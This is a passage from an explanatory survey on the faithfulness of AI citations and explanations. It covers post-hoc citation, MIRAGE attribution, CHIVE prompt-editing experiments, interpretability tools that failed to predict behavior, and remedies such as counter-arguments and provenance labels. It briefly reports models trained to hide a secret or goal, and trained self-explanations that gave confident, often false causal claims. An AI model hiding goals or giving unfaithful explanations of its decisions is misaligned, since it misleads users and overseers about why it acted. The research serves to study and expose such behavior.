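Adding citations to a finished draft is the design least faithful to the model's reasoning, but it can look best when judged only by whether citations are correct. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, used four datasets to compare this design with methods that cite while writing. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterward and 69% of those with citations added during writing. On one dataset, the most advanced method that added citations afterward included 75% of the expected sources, while the most advanced method that cited during writing included 37%. Saxena and colleagues recommend trying methods that add citations afterward first in high-stakes work such as healthcare and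 law.

That advice is sensible if the aim is to give a lawyer something to check. But the study did not measure whether any source influenced an answer, and a separate search run after the draft was finished can't have influenced it. A firm that follows the advice should therefore avoid telling clients that the answer came from the cited sources.

### Reading the model's internals

A developer with full access to a model can look for influence in its internal calculations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a method called MIRAGE that has two steps. It first finds the words in the answer that depended on the documents, by comparing the model's predictions at each word with and without them:

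*m* = KL(P_with ‖ P_without)

MIRAGE calculates *m* using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A large *m* means that the documents changed what the model was likely to write next. For each word with a large *m*, MIRAGE finds the word the model would most likely have written without the documents. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, to find the parts of the documents that made the actual word more likely relative to the alternative.

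Asking why a model produced one word rather than another is better than asking only what made that word likely, because much of a document may raise the chance of any sensible answer. The method still depends on gradients, which describe the effects of tiny changes to the input, and deleting a whole sentence can have a different effect.

For questions in five languages, MIRAGE's citations agreed with human labels 79–87% of the time on average, depending on the settings. A separate model that checked for support agreed with the labels 84% of the time when it had English translations and 68% when it did not. However, the labelers judged only whether a document supported the answer, so high agreement is evidence that the citations are correct, not that they are faithful.

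Buchmann and Gurevych also scored attention-based citations on whether they included the right evidence. Combining these citations with the model's own and a conventional search improved the results by at least 5% on average. Methods that use a model's internals may well produce more faithful citations too, but deleting the cited text and checking whether the answer changes would test that more directly.

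### Editing the prompt and running it again

The methods so far assign influence to documents or sentences. A developer may need to test a more specific explanation, such as a claim that one misleading word caused a mistake. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this automatically. It works as follows:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
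2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
3. The investigator suggests possible causes and edits the prompt to test them, typically in 5 to 15 experiments.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short computer program containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplied a random number by the first value, rounded down and added the second. In 26 of 30 responses, the explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also caused it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the calculation.

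A second model asked to explain this mistake from the transcript alone might have blamed poor arithmetic, which would have been plausible but wrong. CHIVE's explanation has supporting evidence because it correctly predicted what would happen after a change.

A full investigation costs about $1–2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. Most of the money goes to searching for possible causes. An insurer that only wanted to test a reason before printing it could skip the search and rerun the claim a few dozen times without the clause the reason cites.

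Prompt editing can test only the causes that someone thinks of, and an edit may change more than one thing at once. The researchers warn that many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, so they rely on the measured results of the edits instead. An application that turned the explanation into prose for users would have to claim no more than the experiments had established.

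### Three tools that did not help

Developers would have an easier job if they could read a model's reasons directly from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that try to make activations readable:

- Activation oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations.
- Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words.
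- Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a short list of features, each with a label.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated, with and without the tools, whether the edit would substantially change the model's behavior. The researchers then made the edits to get the correct answers. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model spent a night improving the instructions.

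The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior being studied, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A user who saw "parameter names" and "range of values" in such an output could easily guess a connection, and might guess wrong.

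The same kinds of tools have worked in earlier research on models trained to hide a secret or an unusual goal. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases were easier because the hidden subject was absent from the prompt and so stood out. In ordinary use, the cause is already in the prompt, among many other things. They also tested only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that change activations because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the tool is supposed to predict.

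### Training models to give better reasons

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of thousands of prompt edits to train models to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change what they had just done. The training generalized to new cases, to prompts from a different source, and to hint experiments it had left out. Afterward, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from the same transcript.

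The improvement is real, but it doesn't mean the models learned to observe themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Both seem to have learned general facts about how a model behaves that an outsider could also learn. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations, so the question isn't settled.

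Training models to write out their reasons had mixed results. After training, the 397-billion-parameter model was right 68% of the time about whether a hint was responsible for its answer when asked to explain it, up from 59%. The 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. In other cases, the explanations produced after training helped weaker models predict behavior but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific, and often false statements about what would change the answer. A false statement of this kind could be as harmful to Dana as her original letter.

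Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing search agents for unfaithful citations during training, since rewarding correct answers had not made the agents' citations more faithful. The developer would run the planting test on the agent's answers and lower the reward whenever a citation followed the planted words. The test takes little compute and doesn't need a second model as judge.

They have not tested this penalty. An agent might learn to cite more carefully, or it might only learn to spot stray words at the end of a passage, where their test always puts them. Developers could guard against this by varying the position of the words during training and then testing the agent another way, such as by changing the facts in the documents.

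### Pauses and counter-arguments

Other remedies keep the explanation unchanged and try to make people think harder about it. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues of "cognitive forcing", such as making people pause before they can accept an AI's answer. These measures helped people make more correct decisions when the AI was wrong. But people trusted and liked the most effective designs least, and rated them lowest. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably reject the one that prevented the most mistakes.

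A pause gives people time but no new information. It can help an employee notice, on a second look at the photographs, that the pipe had burst, but it can't reveal that the model refused because of earlier claims. Extra thought is also a limited safeguard, since the physicians in the CORA study had to rate every passage and still often abandoned correct answers.

Letting users question the explanation can increase misplaced trust. Suh and colleagues cite a trial by Gaole He and colleagues in which 306 people made decisions about loans. Those who could discuss the AI's prediction with an assistant based on a language model were more engaged and trusted the system more, including when its predictions were wrong.

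Suh and colleagues suggest having the assistant act as a devil's advocate instead of turning feature attributions into a smooth story. It could point out, for example, that SHAP and LIME disagree about which factor mattered most. They offer sample instructions for seven such strategies, but have not tested them. They cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate for groups deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation. The groups found it useful for working out how far to trust the AI. That is encouraging, as is the weak evidence for two-sided explanations, but it doesn't show that the groups made fewer mistakes.

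Counter-arguments can also introduce new unfaithful explanations. One sample instruction tells the assistant to say that the decision would flip if a factor fell by 10%. Dana learns something valuable from this if the application has rerun the model with that change. But if the language model has only inferred this result from a table of scores, she gets another plausible claim about the cause, which may sound more trustworthy because it criticizes the system.

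### Labels that say where a reason came from

The easiest change is to reword the text around the explanation. "Sources used" implies that the model drew on the listed pages. If the application found them afterward, developers could change the label to "Pages found after this answer was written that may support it". They could label a rationale from a second model "Written by another AI system that did not make this decision". Neither label requires extra runs of the model, since the developers already know how their own software works.

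An accurate label stops the application from implying a false cause, though it doesn't tell users the real one. If the insurance customer read that clause 14 had been picked by software after the refusal, they would have a reason to ask what the refusal was based on. But many people would not read the label, and some might take it as a routine disclaimer, like the "may" in Facebook's notices about location.

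A trial could test whether the label on a list of links misleads users by showing everyone the same answer and links but varying the label. Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment with citations, but they varied the number and relevance of the links, not the wording that introduced them. The trial should ask people whether they think the answer would have been different without the linked pages, rather than how much they trust it. If more people said yes under "Sources used" than under "Pages that support this answer", the wording would have created a false belief about the model.

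### Matching the remedy to the question

Each remedy helps with some of the three questions about an explanation and leaves others open.

| Remedy | Is the output right? | Is the content true? | Is it the real cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution by removal | Indirectly, if an influential source fails to support the answer | No | Yes, for parts of the input, but poorly when the model already knows the answer |
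| Choosing evidence first | Makes checking easier | Yes, if the software verifies the quotations | Not guaranteed |
| Reading internals with MIRAGE | Makes checking easier | Often, judging by human labels | Designed for this, but tested mainly on support |
| Editing the prompt and rerunning | No | No | Yes, for causes that someone tests |
| Training models to predict the effect of edits | No | No | Partly, with no clear gain over a strong outside model |
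| Penalizing citations that follow planted words | No | Possibly | Intended to help, but untested |
| Forced pauses | Yes, if the user can judge the case | Only if the user checks it | No |
| Counter-arguments | Possibly | Possibly | Only if reruns back them up |
| Labels on who wrote the reason and when | No | No | Remove a false claim without supplying the true cause |

Making explanations more relevant can make misleading ones harder to spot. If the insurer improves its search so that it always finds a clause that fits the claim, customers will have less reason to suspect that the clause they see had nothing to do with the refusal.
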